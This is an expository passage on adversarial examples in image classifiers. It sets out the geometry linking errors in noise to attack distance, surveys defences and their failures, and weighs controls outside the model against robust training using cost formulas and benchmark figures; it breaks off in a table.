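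3. The noisy image is an error when $u\cdot z$ exceeds $d$. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve number falls below $t$, then

$$\mu=P(u\cdot z>d)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

4. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The minus sign makes the distance positive, since $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative for any error rate below one half.

Ford and colleagues work through an example with pixel values between 0 and 1 and noise of $\sigma=0.1$. If the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance $0.1\times2.33$, or about 0.23, from the original. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions, so a typical noisy copy is at distance $\sigma\sqrt{n}=0.1\times\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the original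 than a typical noisy copy is.

This happens because noise spreads its changes over 3,072 directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary. Noise typically moves the image about 0.1 along that direction, and reaches 0.23 in 1% of cases. An attacker who knows the direction can put the entire change into it. With only three dimensions, this gap would disappear, because a typical noisy point would be 0.17 from the original image, closer than the nearest error.

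Even a large cut in the error rate moves the nearest error only a little. With the same noise, the formula gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.60 |

The error rate would need more than 600 zeros after the decimal point for the nearest error to be at a distance of 5.54, as far away as the noisy images.

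This supports much of the case for a separate measure. An engineer who cuts noise errors from 1% to one in a million has removed 9,999 of every 10,000, yet an attacker who can move the image by 0.5 still succeeds. The formula also uses the error rate in noise, not the ordinary error rate. Two models with the same accuracy on untouched photographs can have very different error rates in noise, so even by this standard, it is not enough for a company to publish only ordinary accuracy.

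The formula does not imply that attacks have a separate cause, because anyone who knows $\sigma$ and $\mu$ for a linear model can use it to calculate the distance to the nearest error without running an attack. However, the bank cannot use the formula to predict how often a forger will submit that error. The arguments about selection and repetition apply to that frequency.

### The isoperimetric inequality

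Neural networks are not linear, so they need not obey this formula. Ford and colleagues establish part of the connection for every model with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975. In the oldest result of this kind, a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that noise lands in a set. Among all error sets with the same probability, a half-space has the fewest noisy images close to it.

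In symbols, let $\varepsilon^*$ be the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error. If the error rate $\mu$ in that noise is below one half, then

$$\varepsilon^*\le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

and the two sides are equal when the error set is a half-space. The linear model is therefore the best case, and at a given error rate no design or training method can do better. A fuller version of the theorem gives the share of noisy images within any distance $\varepsilon$ of an error:

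$$P_{x\sim q}\,[\,d(x,E)\le\varepsilon\,]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

If a model misclassifies 1% of noisy images at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of all such images lie within a distance of 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47.

But the theorem applies to noisy images, and attackers usually start from clean ones. A model could correctly label everything within a distance of 5.7 from a photograph and mislabel everything beyond. Noise of $\sigma=0.1$ would push about 1% of copies past that limit. Most noisy copies would lie just inside it, close to errors, as the theorem requires. The photograph itself would be 5.7 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as the linear formula predicts. Only experiments can show whether real models have error sets like this.

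### How closely real models followed the prediction

Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 models and two ImageNet models, ImageNet being a dataset of larger photographs. For each dataset, one model received ordinary training and another was trained on noisy images. The third CIFAR-10 model received adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images.

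For each test photograph, the researchers found the noise level at which the model got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then ran an attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the model's loss, and recorded the distance to the nearest error it found. For most photographs, this distance was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained model departed from the prediction the most, and its errors were farther away than its performance in noise implied. These distances are upper limits, because a better search might find a closer error.

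The model labeled 0.1% of copies of one ImageNet panda photograph "miniature poodle" when noise of $\sigma=0.08$ was added. From that rate, the linear formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246 from the original, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the distance predicted for one wrong label can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

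The researchers then repeated the search from noisy photographs, where the theorem sets a strict limit. All five models were already close to that limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved errors farther from the noisy images, but mainly by lowering the error rate in noise. This supports the claim that resistance to attack and resistance to noise improve together.

A model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was an exception. Adversarial training had made it resistant to small changes, but its accuracy on images with Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. When pixels were randomly blackened, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The model appeared to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes and makes the model far from linear. Developers can therefore sometimes make a model more resistant to one attack but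 less robust to ordinary noise. All these models date from 2019 or earlier.

### The attacker who changes nothing

An attacker may not need to alter an image. In the test set attack, which Gilmer and colleagues proposed as a check on published defences, the attacker submits natural inputs until the model misclassifies one. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable, because each had some reported errors on its ordinary test set.

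Any defence that raises the ordinary error rate shortens the attacker's search, and Gilmer and colleagues cited eleven papers whose defences did so. Ford and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 images with a very mild change in contrast, an ordinary model was wrong 5.3% of the time and a model adversarially trained to resist attack was wrong 13.4% of the time. Someone submitting such images at random would need, on average, about 19 tries to find an error in the ordinary model and seven or eight in the adversarially trained one.

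Gilmer and colleagues found that people also looked for errors for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, had posted photographs that fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These users presumably had no special expertise in machine learning. The researchers also drew a line at a random angle across handwritten digits and submitted them to the strongest MNIST defence of the time. It took a median of six attempts to find an error. The defence had withstood many attempts to break it with small pixel changes, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to small changes.

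These examples support the advice to treat a defence that raises ordinary error as making a system less secure, though Goodfellow disagreed with that advice. It fits best when the attacker will accept any mistake, because every extra ordinary error then helps the attacker.

### Errors too rare to find by sampling

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested whether a model with almost no errors is safe from attackers who exploit errors. They used an artificial task in which every correct answer is known exactly. A network had to tell which of two spheres a point came from. The spheres had the same centre in a space of 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3.

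After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then moved points along their own sphere, so that each altered point remained a valid input with the same correct answer. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

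Random testing cannot show exactly how rare these errors were. Twenty million correct answers without an error imply, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about one in 7 million. "Adversarial Spheres" puts the rate below one in 10 million, and "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" puts it below one in 100 million.

A simpler network provides better evidence that errors can exist at such low rates, because its boundary has an exact formula:

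$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1$$

The $z_i$ are the coordinates of a point after a rotation, and the $\alpha_i$ are numbers that the network learns. The network makes no errors if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range. The network still made no errors on 20 million random points, and the researchers estimated its true error rate at about $10^{-20}$. On a typical point, values that are too high cancel out those that are too low in the sum. An attacker can choose a point whose coordinates are concentrated where the values are wrong. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a solution with no errors.

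The researchers also proved a limit on the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. For an error rate $\mu$ in $n$ dimensions, it is approximately

$$d(E)\le\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of one in 10 million, the limit is 0.23, not far above the measured 0.18. They trained 60 networks, with three designs and up to 29 million parameters, and found all of them close to the limit whenever the networks made enough errors to measure. On this task, developers can protect a model against small changes only by greatly reducing its ordinary errors. The limit also means that most errors are a short step from some correctly classified point, so in this setting an error that an attacker found shows no sign of tampering.

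The sphere result supports the claim that attacks exploit ordinary errors, because removing all the ordinary errors also removes every opportunity for attack. But it also supports the other side, because an attacker easily found errors that no realistic random test would have revealed.

### Replies and later tests

The same paper raised the first doubts about applying the sphere result to photographs. It described a hypothetical error set for MNIST that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The network could therefore have been much more resistant to induced errors without making fewer ordinary ones. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) then gave a method for building a robust classifier on the sphere data, although standard networks struggle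 to learn one.

The sphere proof depends on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not extremely small. Natural images may not be distributed this way. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration in real datasets and concluded that it was not the only reason existing models are vulnerable. Using a more accurate method, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) concluded that it was not the main reason on the image benchmarks tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere limit probably does not explain practical attacks by itself.

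These replies weaken the claim that a few mistakes on untouched photographs make nearby errors inevitable. They do not affect the inequality that Ford and colleagues used, because Gaussian noise has the required geometry whatever the photographs are like. The pattern that Ford and colleagues measured on untouched photographs also still holds for the models they tested.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the effect of dimension more directly. They trained 192 networks on three image datasets, each reduced to several resolutions with the same content. Every image class occupied far too small a region for the inevitability theorems to apply, but attacks still needed less change per pixel at higher resolution. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, the average squared change needed to defeat the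 most robust models on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another.

Part of this fall comes from averaging over more pixels. The larger images have 39 times as many, so a change of the same total size would produce a 39-fold fall in the average. The straight-line distance to an error must therefore have grown, by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.5. This broadly fits the linear formula, in which the distance depends on performance in noise and not directly on the number of pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry and the data or the design of the networks.

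Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli offer a rival explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). They studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat", most of which look like random noise to a person. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 to 20. The region these images occupy extends in so many directions that it passes close to almost every photograph, including those of dogs and trucks. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the best had about 250 dimensions.

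This explanation concerns the region a network assigns to each class, whereas Ford and colleagues' concerns the network's error rate in noise. It still attributes induced errors to a general fault in what the network has learned, which an attacker exploits. However, the correlation does not establish the cause, and Salvatore and colleagues demonstrate the causal link only in a simplified mathematical model. They also note that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist.

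### Lowering error under many disturbances

People who hold this view advise developers to reduce errors under a wide range of disturbances, and not to train against one attack and report success against it. Ford and colleagues support the advice with results on 15 or more types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models, averaged over those levels:

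| Disturbance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on mild noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise (random speckling) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training made the model more accurate on noisy and blurred images but less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. At the lowest contrast tested, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary model. A developer who tested only small adversarial changes would have missed this loss. Training on noise had a similar weakness.

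Accuracy in noise is also much easier to measure than resistance to attack, because testing with a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Ford and colleagues examined several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had already defeated. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have revealed their weakness. Poor results on such a test are a reason to doubt a defence, but the MNIST exception shows that the test cannot measure resistance to attack by itself.

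A model that performs well on the disturbances used in training may not perform well on others. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on noise and found that it labelled 57% of very noisy images correctly. On versions of the same images saved as compressed files, accuracy fell to 10%, although people could hardly see the difference and nobody had attacked the model. Gilmer and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on types of alteration left out of training. They consider such tests more reliable than measurements against a restricted worst-case attack, but still limited and unlikely to stop an intelligent adversary.

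More recent methods use the link between noise and distance as a defence. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes randomized smoothing, in which the system classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If at least 99% of all possible copies with noise of $\sigma=0.1$ would get the same label, no change smaller than 0.23 can alter the system's answer. This is the same distance as in Ford and colleagues' example, but here it is a guaranteed minimum. The guarantee covers only changes within that distance, so it does not apply to a forger who submits an entirely new document.

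## The view that this is a security risk to manage around the model

People who treat induced errors as a security risk advise most operators to spend their money on controls around the model and leave the model itself alone. A bank, for example, can check who is uploading documents, limit how often they try, and have an employee review the documents behind its largest loans. These controls can stop a forger who draws a new licence from scratch, which a guarantee about small changes to an input does not. People who hold this view accept that a determined attacker can fool almost any model, but they doubt that many attackers will bother if an easier route exists, and they think changing another part of the system usually costs less than making the model more resistant.

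### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by how freely they can choose the input, then looked for a real product or service that each kind might attack.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Real setting |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so slightly that no person could tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
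| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Getting a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message or function | Sending spam, which must still advertise the product |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The human audience largely determines how subtle an attacker has to be. People watching a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border, so the pirate can make large, obvious changes. The banned visitor can use any disguise that looks normal to the guards. The phone thief has no audience, so the attack doesn't need to be subtle at all.

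The table has an empty cell because Gilmer and colleagues could find no real setting in 2018 for the indistinguishable change. Yet they found well over fifty papers on defences whose rules come closest to that kind of change, giving the attacker a randomly chosen image and allowing only small changes to it. Some attackers would benefit from subtlety, since it makes an attack easier to deny and slower to discover, but an attacker who could not manage a subtle change would make a larger one.

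A defence built for small changes may do nothing against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest defence of the time for handwritten digit recognition by altering only the background pixels, which left the digits clear to read. The defended model got every image wrong. An operator who defends only against small changes may therefore have no protection from the most likely attackers.

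### Knocking the sign over

Papers on adversarial inputs often warn that someone could put stickers on a stop sign and make a self-driving car miss it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could cause a crash by putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. Knocking it down works from every angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning, whereas a sticker takes expertise to design and may fail on the car's actual model or in a different light.

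A self-driving car also has to cope with missing or misleading signs when nobody is attacking it. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack signs they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. If the car's control system can handle all of these safely, it can also handle many attacks on the sign classifier. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that a manufacturer should want a classifier that resists subtle stickers but misreads ordinary signs more often.

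They apply the same test to other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines can use a retractable plate cover, which also defeats a human reviewer, whereas a plate designed to confuse the software may only lead to a human reviewing the photograph. An intruder who must get past both a guard and a camera would prefer a good prosthetic mask to patterned glasses that fool only the camera. In each case the attacker has an easier method that a more robust classifier would not stop.

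A later experiment by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, supports part of this argument. Without access to the cars' software, they tested four commercial car models against published sticker attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. But stickers did defeat certain functions of the commercial systems every time, so a manufacturer cannot assume that its car is safe.

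Wang and colleagues think the rate is low partly because of a feature outside the classifier. Once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it. A sticker therefore has to hide the sign at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

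The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one false detection is enough. If the fake sign has a 10% chance of being detected at each of 20 moments, the attack succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Depending on the surrounding system, a product can therefore be fairly safe with a weak classifier or unsafe with a fairly good one, so an operator has to test the whole system.

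### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), turn the argument into a calculation. They compare a normal model with a robust one that makes more ordinary mistakes, and ask how much accuracy an operator can afford to give up. The calculation uses five quantities:

- $A$ is the normal model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.
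- $p$ is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- $z$ is the accuracy that the robust model loses on ordinary inputs, so that its accuracy is $A-z$.
- $c_n$ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- $c_a$ is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.

They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds. They describe the robust model as stopping every attack, but their equation lets attacks through at the robust model's ordinary error rate, $1-A+z$. The two models cost the same per input when

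$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a p(1-A+z)$$

The first term on each side is the cost of ordinary errors, and the second is the cost of successful attacks. The break-even loss follows in three steps.

1. Subtracting the normal model's ordinary errors from both sides leaves $c_a p = c_n(1-p)z + c_a p(1-A+z)$.
2. Collecting the attack terms on the left gives $c_a p(A-z) = c_n(1-p)z$. The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what its extra ordinary errors cost.
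3. Solving for $z$ gives

$$z=\frac{p\,c_a A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a p}$$

The robust model is worth having only if it loses less accuracy than this. (The simplified equation printed in the paper omits a factor of $z$, but its worked example is correct.)

In that example, the normal model is 95% accurate, attacks make up 1% of inputs, and both kinds of error have equal costs. The formula then reduces to $z=pA$, or 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must reach 94.05% accuracy. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model, because such models usually lose more than 0.95 points of accuracy.

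The conclusion depends heavily on the equal costs, as they acknowledge. They give the example of a loan approved in error. An honest borrower may return the money, or a court can order repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that will not cooperate. If an induced error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, then

$$z=\frac{0.01\times100\times0.95}{0.99+1}\approx0.477$$

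and the robust model need only reach about 47%. It could get more than half of ordinary inputs wrong and still be the cheaper choice.

The other assumption to question is that the robust model stops nearly every attack. Robust accuracy is normally well below ordinary accuracy, so it needs its own symbol, $R$. The saving on attacks becomes $c_a pR$, and the break-even loss is

$$z=\frac{p\,c_a R}{c_n(1-p)}$$

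If induced and ordinary errors cost the same, 1% of inputs are attacks and robust accuracy is 50%, the robust model can lose only about 0.5 points of accuracy and must reach roughly 94.5%. Halving the protection roughly halves the accuracy an operator can give up for it. If an induced error costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss rises about fiftyfold in the original formula, so the operator most needs an accurate estimate of what an induced error costs.

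Raff and colleagues also write that a robust model helps most where the normal model is least accurate. Their equation implies the opposite, because the permitted loss rises with $A$.

The formula explains why this view favours controls outside the model. In the earlier example, a wrong rejection cost the bank $5 and an accepted forgery cost $2,000, and one forger submitted 500 forgeries among a million documents a day. A robust model that stopped half of them would save $500,000 a day. It would lose the whole saving if it also rejected 100,000 more valid documents, which is a drop in accuracy of 10 points. (The bank would probably object long before that, since $5 of staff time does not cover the customers who leave.)

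If the bank instead blocks any template after ten uses, the forger gets ten documents through, and a robust model that stopped half of them would save only $10,000 a day. An extra 2,000 rejections, or a loss of 0.2 points of accuracy, would cancel that saving. The rule therefore removes 98% of the financial case for a robust model. A forger who varied the template would get more documents through, so the real reduction would be smaller, but the bank can introduce the rule in an afternoon and withdraw it if customers complain.

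The robust model's other disadvantage is the computation needed to train it. Raff and colleagues estimate that it can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much as a normal model, and a company that retrains every quarter needs that much each time. The multiple depends on the method. With adversarial training, the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in each attack, so ten steps take about ten times as long.

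Operators still need to measure adversarial errors separately. An operator deciding whether to leave the model unchanged has to estimate $p$, $c_a$ and $R$, and an ordinary error rate contains none of them.

### When the share of attacks changes

The number of attacks depends on which model the operator chooses, because attackers respond to success. A forger whose first document passes will send more, and others may copy the method. The equation omits this effect because it has the same $p$ on both sides.

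Suppose attacks begin at 1% of inputs. Against the normal model they all work, and the share grows to 5%. Against a robust model that stops half of them, it stays at 1%. With 95% accuracy and equal costs, the normal model's total error rate is

$$0.95\times0.05+0.05=9.75\%$$

and the robust model's is

$$0.99\times(0.05+z)+0.01\times0.5$$

The two are equal when $z$ is about 4.3 points. With a fixed share of 1%, the permitted loss was 0.5 points. These growth figures are invented, but they show that an operator who measures attacks today and treats the result as permanent could set the value of a robust model several times too low.

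Deterrence can also come from outside the model. Attackers who find the classifier hard to fool may turn to another weakness, such as a dishonest employee, in which case a robust model would reduce attacks on itself more than it reduced fraud. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often deploy malware detectors knowing that a motivated attacker can fool them, and use them where attackers have little financial reason to try.

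Raff and colleagues recommend that operators check a random sample of predictions by hand to put an upper limit on $p$. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs contain no attacks, $p$ is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to the period sampled, and only if the reviewers can recognise an attack. In an overview of which attacks are realistic, Raff and colleagues rate $p$ as "low" or "medium" for attackers without full knowledge of the model. They based these ratings on their own judgement, not on counts of attacks.

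### What happened to the 7.1% defence

The threshold that Goodfellow cited comes from an earlier calculation of the same kind, in which a defence became worthwhile if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The threshold appears in a plot that Gilmer and colleagues reproduced, and the defence is adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow introduced in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Logits are the raw scores that a classifier computes for each category before it picks one. During training, the developers attack each image and penalise the model if its scores for the altered image differ from its scores for the original.

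On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attack for their method, compared with 0.7% for normal training and 3.9% for the version of adversarial training they used as a baseline. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255 and aimed for a particular wrong label. In the plot, the baseline was not the best choice at any share of attackers.

For equal costs, the threshold has a simple form. If a defence loses $z$ on ordinary inputs and gains $G$ in accuracy under attack, it pays off when the share of attacks exceeds

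$$p^*=\frac{z}{z+G}$$

If the plot used the published accuracies, then $G$ was 27.2 points, and a threshold of 7.1% means the defence lost about 2.1 points of accuracy on ordinary images.

Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. The original evaluation had used at most ten attack steps. Engstrom and colleagues ran up to 1,000, which reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. If accuracy under attack is 0.6% rather than 27.9%, the defence gains nothing over normal training and would not be justified however large the share of attackers. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

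Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested a different released model, tuned for a smaller version of ImageNet, and reduced its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%. They explained that the weaker attack had failed because it changes the input in steps that raise the loss, and logit pairing can create small peaks in the loss where the attack gets stuck. An attacker can still find the errors by taking larger steps and restarting from many random points. Two variants of the defence that need less computation lost almost all their resistance, with the accuracy of one falling from 70.6% to 5.0% on handwritten digits. Versions of adversarial logit pairing that Mosbach and colleagues trained themselves kept some resistance, and the best of them did slightly better than adversarial training alone on all three datasets.

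Their figures make it possible to compute the threshold for defences that survived a strong attack. The last row uses the April 2026 RobustBench leaderboard.

| Images and defence | Ordinary accuracy, normal → defended | Accuracy under attack, normal → defended | Share of attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logit pairing with adversarial training (2018) | 99.2% → 98.3% | 0.0% → 89.9% | 1.0% |
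| CIFAR-10, logit pairing, 16-step limit (2018) | 83.0% → 71.5% | 0.0% → 10.7% | 52% |
| Small ImageNet, adversarial training, 16-step limit (2018) | 53.0% → 41.2% | 0.4% → 16.3% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, top-ranked model, 8-step limit (2026) | 94.78% → 93.68% | 0.0% → 73.71% | 1.5% |

In 2018, at equal costs, these defences were justified for an operator with colour photographs only if about half the inputs were attacked. That strongly supported leaving the model alone. The 2026 figure supports this view much less, although part of the difference comes from the smaller limit on the attacker, and the table leaves out the cost of training. All four rows also assume that attackers make small pixel changes. For the pirate with the cropped boxing match, an operator would have to measure $G$ again, and it might be close to zero.

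### Controls outside the model

The simplest control is to limit how often someone can try to fool the model. Goodfellow's attacker needed about 50 attempts to find a mistake. At one answer per day, those attempts would take seven weeks instead of a few minutes. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban anyone who uploads a prohibited image, which leaves the attacker one failed attempt per account.

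Per-account limits are useless if accounts are free, so operators combine them with identity checks. Raff and colleagues propose requiring a credit card or a physical security key for access. They recommend making the check harder to get past than the model is to fool, so that the check sets the minimum effort an attack requires.

An operator can also limit the information the system returns. Raff and colleagues recommend that a face-recognition service return only "match" or "no match". An attacker who sees a score rise from 0.71 to 0.74 knows that the last change helped, but cannot tell this from two "no match" results. Withholding scores slows an attack but does not prevent it, because some methods need only the final label.

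Some controls make the classifier's judgement less important. If the issuing authority put a digital signature on each licence, the bank could verify the signature, and a convincing picture would no longer be enough. Raff and colleagues suggest that an office that approves invoices by face recognition register people in person and give each of them a cryptographic key to sign with. For voice recognition, they suggest accepting calls only from phones registered in advance. Apple's face unlock uses a depth map and a heat image as well as a photograph, so a printed picture of the owner lacks two of the three things it checks.

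Human review works best where an attack is obvious to people. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed patch, worn on a hat, that confuses face recognition. Anyone looking at the image could crop out the patch, and might well wonder why the person was wearing it. Gilmer and colleagues mention a lighter form of review, in which a voice assistant notifies its owner whenever it receives a command. But review takes staff time, and it does little to catch a forged licence that looks perfect to a clerk.

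Operators can also shorten the useful life of an attack or reduce what it earns. Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining, perhaps every quarter, so that an input designed for the old model may fail on the new one. They cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with perfect knowledge. Retraining helps less if the new model resembles the old one, because attacks can transfer between them. A bank that held new loans for three days before paying them out could cancel some of the fraudulent ones, which would lower $c_a$ without preventing any errors.

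Raff and colleagues reviewed eight reported attacks and thought that such controls could have dealt with most of them. They admit that the controls inconvenience users and make work for engineers. Some products cannot use them at all. A spam filter cannot require a credit card from everyone who sends an email, and a car cannot check who put up a road sign.

### Where a robust model is still needed

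Raff and colleagues make exceptions to their advice. They recommend robust models for institutions whose attackers stand to gain a great deal, such as banks, and for governments and their suppliers, who may face other states with the resources to try many methods at once. They also recommend them for companies whose models go into other companies' products, because one weakness could expose every customer. The bank with the document checker is therefore an exception. They think hospitals mostly are not, since criminals currently earn more from them by locking their computers and demanding a ransom.

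Raff and colleagues make a further exception for software that runs on the customer's own device, where they consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies. Attackers with full knowledge of a model are rare when it stays on the company's servers, because anyone who has broken in far enough to copy it can usually do more direct damage. But anyone can buy an antivirus program and take it apart. Researchers did this with a product from the company Cylance, found text that the program treated as a sign of harmless software, and added it to malicious files, which the program then let through. Limits on queries do not help when the attacker owns a copy.

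Raff and colleagues advise organisations in these groups to list every model in use and the attacks it might face, then make the most exposed ones robust with methods suited to the task, while keeping the controls outside the model. They say other companies should still include robustness in their long-term plans. As a company strengthens its passwords, networks and staff checks, they expect fooling the model to eventually become the easiest way in.

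## Whether ordinary accuracy predicts resistance to attack

People who regard errors induced by an attacker as a separate property from ordinary accuracy think equally accurate models can differ greatly under attack. If they are right, a bank should not choose its document checker by error rate alone. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call resistance to attack a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", so a model could improve on one without improving on the other.

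People who regard induced errors as ordinary ones expect a link between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack, but a looser one than it may seem. Ford and colleagues' distance formula uses the error rate in noise, not the ordinary error rate. The question matters less to those who would manage the risk around the model. They mainly need to know how much less accurate a robust model is, since their break-even calculation depends on it.

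### Equally accurate models under attack

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images but very different accuracy under attack. RobustBench gives both figures for 99 CIFAR-10 models at the eight-step limit. The top-ranked model labels 93.68% of untouched images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Another model, trained with a 2020 method intended to make it robust, labels 93.79% of untouched images correctly but only 0.26% under attack.

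Twelve models on the list have an ordinary accuracy of at least 93%. Under attack, ten of them are still between 63.9% and 73.7% accurate, but the accuracy of the other two falls almost to zero. Accuracy under attack is no better at predicting ordinary accuracy. Two models are both a little over 57% accurate under attack, but one labels 85.29% of unaltered images correctly and the other 91.73%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the RobustBench models with the best conventional models on the same images. The table combines its results for the conventional models with those for the leading robust models. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

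| Images | Attack limit | Robust model, untouched images | Robust model, under attack | Best conventional model, untouched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The ImageNet attacker works under half the limit used in the other rows, so that row is not directly comparable with them. Its robust accuracy may also be slightly high, because it was measured with a standard set of attacks. When testers adapted an attack to the same defence on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 75.28% to 73.10%. The newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, according to Bunzel, so these results do not show how well the large general-purpose models of 2026 would perform as classifiers.

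### The effect of data and size

Among models trained to resist attack, accuracy and resistance rise together. Bunzel finds that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% accuracy on untouched images, compared with 87.49% for all 98 robust models. The top ten are also more accurate than average on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack can rise together, and one likely reason is that more training data helps with both. RobustBench lists two copies of one large network from 2020. The copy trained on only the standard images scores 85.29% on untouched images and 57.14% under attack. The copy also trained on extra images scores 91.10% on untouched images and 65.87% under attack.

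A larger network helps too, and an ordinary test can miss most of the benefit. In 2021 one team trained networks of three sizes with the same 100 million synthetic images:

| Network | Untouched images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 87.35% | 58.50% |
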